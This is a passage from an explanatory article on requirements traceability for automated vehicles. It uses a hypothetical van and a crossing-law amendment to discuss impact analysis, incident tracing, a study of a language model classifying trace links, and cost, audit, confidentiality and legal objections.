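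Engineers and lawyers then reassess each item. If they change "pedestrian" to "pedestrian or cyclist" in the requirement, they also have to increase the 7 meters, because a cyclist riding at 5 m/s covers about 26 meters while the van is stopping. The detector would then have to find cyclists much farther to the side, where parked cars may hide them. If it can't, the van needs a new requirement to slow down before crossings. At 30 km/h it would stop in about 3.3 seconds, and a cyclist would cover only about 16 meters in that time.

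The reassessment may leave a link unchanged, connect it to different items, change the type of relation, or remove it. Guo and colleagues criticize automated methods that delete an old link and create a new one, because this can erase the record of who made the link, why, and how it changed. Teams need this record for audits. They may also need it after an accident that happened before the amendment, because investigators will ask how the developers interpreted the old law.

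The new tests should cover the need as well as the amendment. Engineers would test the van with cyclists approaching at different speeds and from both sides, and repeat the tests with pedestrians. They would also include cyclists who ride past the crossing without using it, because a van that stops for everyone within 26 meters might comply with section 26 and still annoy its passengers or surprise the driver behind.

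### Software releases and field incidents

A software release changes something in the middle of the chain, so engineers have to follow the links in both directions. If they replace the van's prediction software, they follow the links up to find the needs it serves and down to find the tests to repeat. Such a search could have found both school bus requirements before Waymo's August 2025 release.

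After an incident, engineers start from what the vehicle did and work back to the earliest step that was wrong. If the van failed to stop for the running child, that step would be the assumption about 7 meters. They then trace forward from the assumption to every other requirement that uses it, since those are suspect too, including requirements for crossings where nothing has happened yet. A test of the repair should repeat the incident and vary it, with children who start from other distances or come out from behind a parked car. Waymo's school bus fix shows why the test should include variations, since it removed one reported cause but did not ensure that the cars stayed stopped.

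In a survey cited by Wei and colleagues, nearly 65% of practitioners called managing requirement changes a significant challenge. In *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024), most participants named traceability and change analysis as main challenges of working with security assurance cases. In *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (2023), Agrawal and Cleland-Huang attribute the difficulty of keeping assurance cases current to a disconnect between safety analysis and development. A team can reduce that disconnect by including the affected claims in every impact analysis, so that no release goes out with an argument that still describes the previous software.

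Language models could help with the reviews. The company that Niu and colleagues worked with spends several weeks a year checking its requirements and links by hand. The best model the researchers tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classified each of the 2,132 links as valid or invalid after being given similar links that people had already judged. It was right 98.87% of the time, making about 24 errors, whereas accepting every link would have produced 219. When the requirements were worded unlike any in its examples, its accuracy was 97.13%.

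That is good enough to decide which links people should check first, at least for such requirements. But the texts followed only four patterns, and the prompt limited the model to checking whether the right message or signal appeared. A model would have no comparable pattern for judging whether 7 meters is a fair reading of "near".

### Cost, box-ticking, secrecy and lawsuits

Cost is the most common objection to traceability. *Why don't we trace?* (Ruiz, Hu and Dalpiaz, 2023) reports a survey of 55 practitioners in which 80% agreed that cost was the main obstacle to better traceability, but only 37% thought it outweighed the benefits. Among people working on safety-critical systems, 32% thought so, compared with 48% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. These are opinions from volunteers, and people who consider traceability a waste of time may not have answered. One interviewee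 observed that the people who benefit from traceability are mostly not the ones who pay for it.

Teams can reduce the cost by making fewer links. *SoK* (2026), a review of traceability research, advises deciding what a link is for before creating it, since links without a purpose need upkeep but are of little use. *Why and How Your Traceability Should Evolve*, based on work with an automotive supplier, describes managing links flexibly within a team and more formally where they cross team or company boundaries. For the van, the links behind permissions, exceptions and shared assumptions probably deserve the most care. But nobody has shown what a full chain costs for an automated vehicle or how many failures it prevents, so a manager could reasonably doubt that it is worth the investment.

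The objection that links are paperwork for auditors is largely right about coverage percentages, as the van's perfect scores showed. Incentives make the problem worse. Among the small group of safety-critical practitioners in Ruiz and colleagues' survey who used traceability, 65% gave a mandate as a reason and 47% gave expected benefits. An auditor can test whether the links work by proposing a change, such as the amendment for cyclists, asking the team to list the affected maneuvers within an hour, and comparing that list with one that an independent engineer has prepared. Links made up the week before the audit are unlikely to pass this test.

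Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and Maro and colleagues list confidentiality among the obstacles to exchanging links between companies. Niu and colleagues could publish only fictitious examples of the requirements they studied. An assessor bound by confidentiality can examine detector thresholds and training data that competitors should not see. A company has a weaker case for keeping its interpretation of section 26 secret, because the law is public and the interpretation affects pedestrians. The case is less clear-cut for some numbers, such as the distance at which a van ignores a pedestrian, which might reveal something about the van's sensors but also affects everyone standing near the crossing.

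Lawyers may worry that a recorded assumption will be used against the company. After a crash, "anyone who could reach the crossing is within 7 meters" would look bad in court, particularly if a manager had overruled an engineer's objection to it. This worry could lead people to write vaguely or discuss difficult decisions only by phone, which would defeat the purpose of the record. But keeping no record doesn't remove the legal risk, since NHTSA's questions to Waymo covered emails, minutes and notes as well as formal documents. A dated record can also help a company show that it considered the danger and had sensible reasons for its choice. If the record shows that the company knew about the danger to running children and did nothing, the people injured have a good claim to see it.
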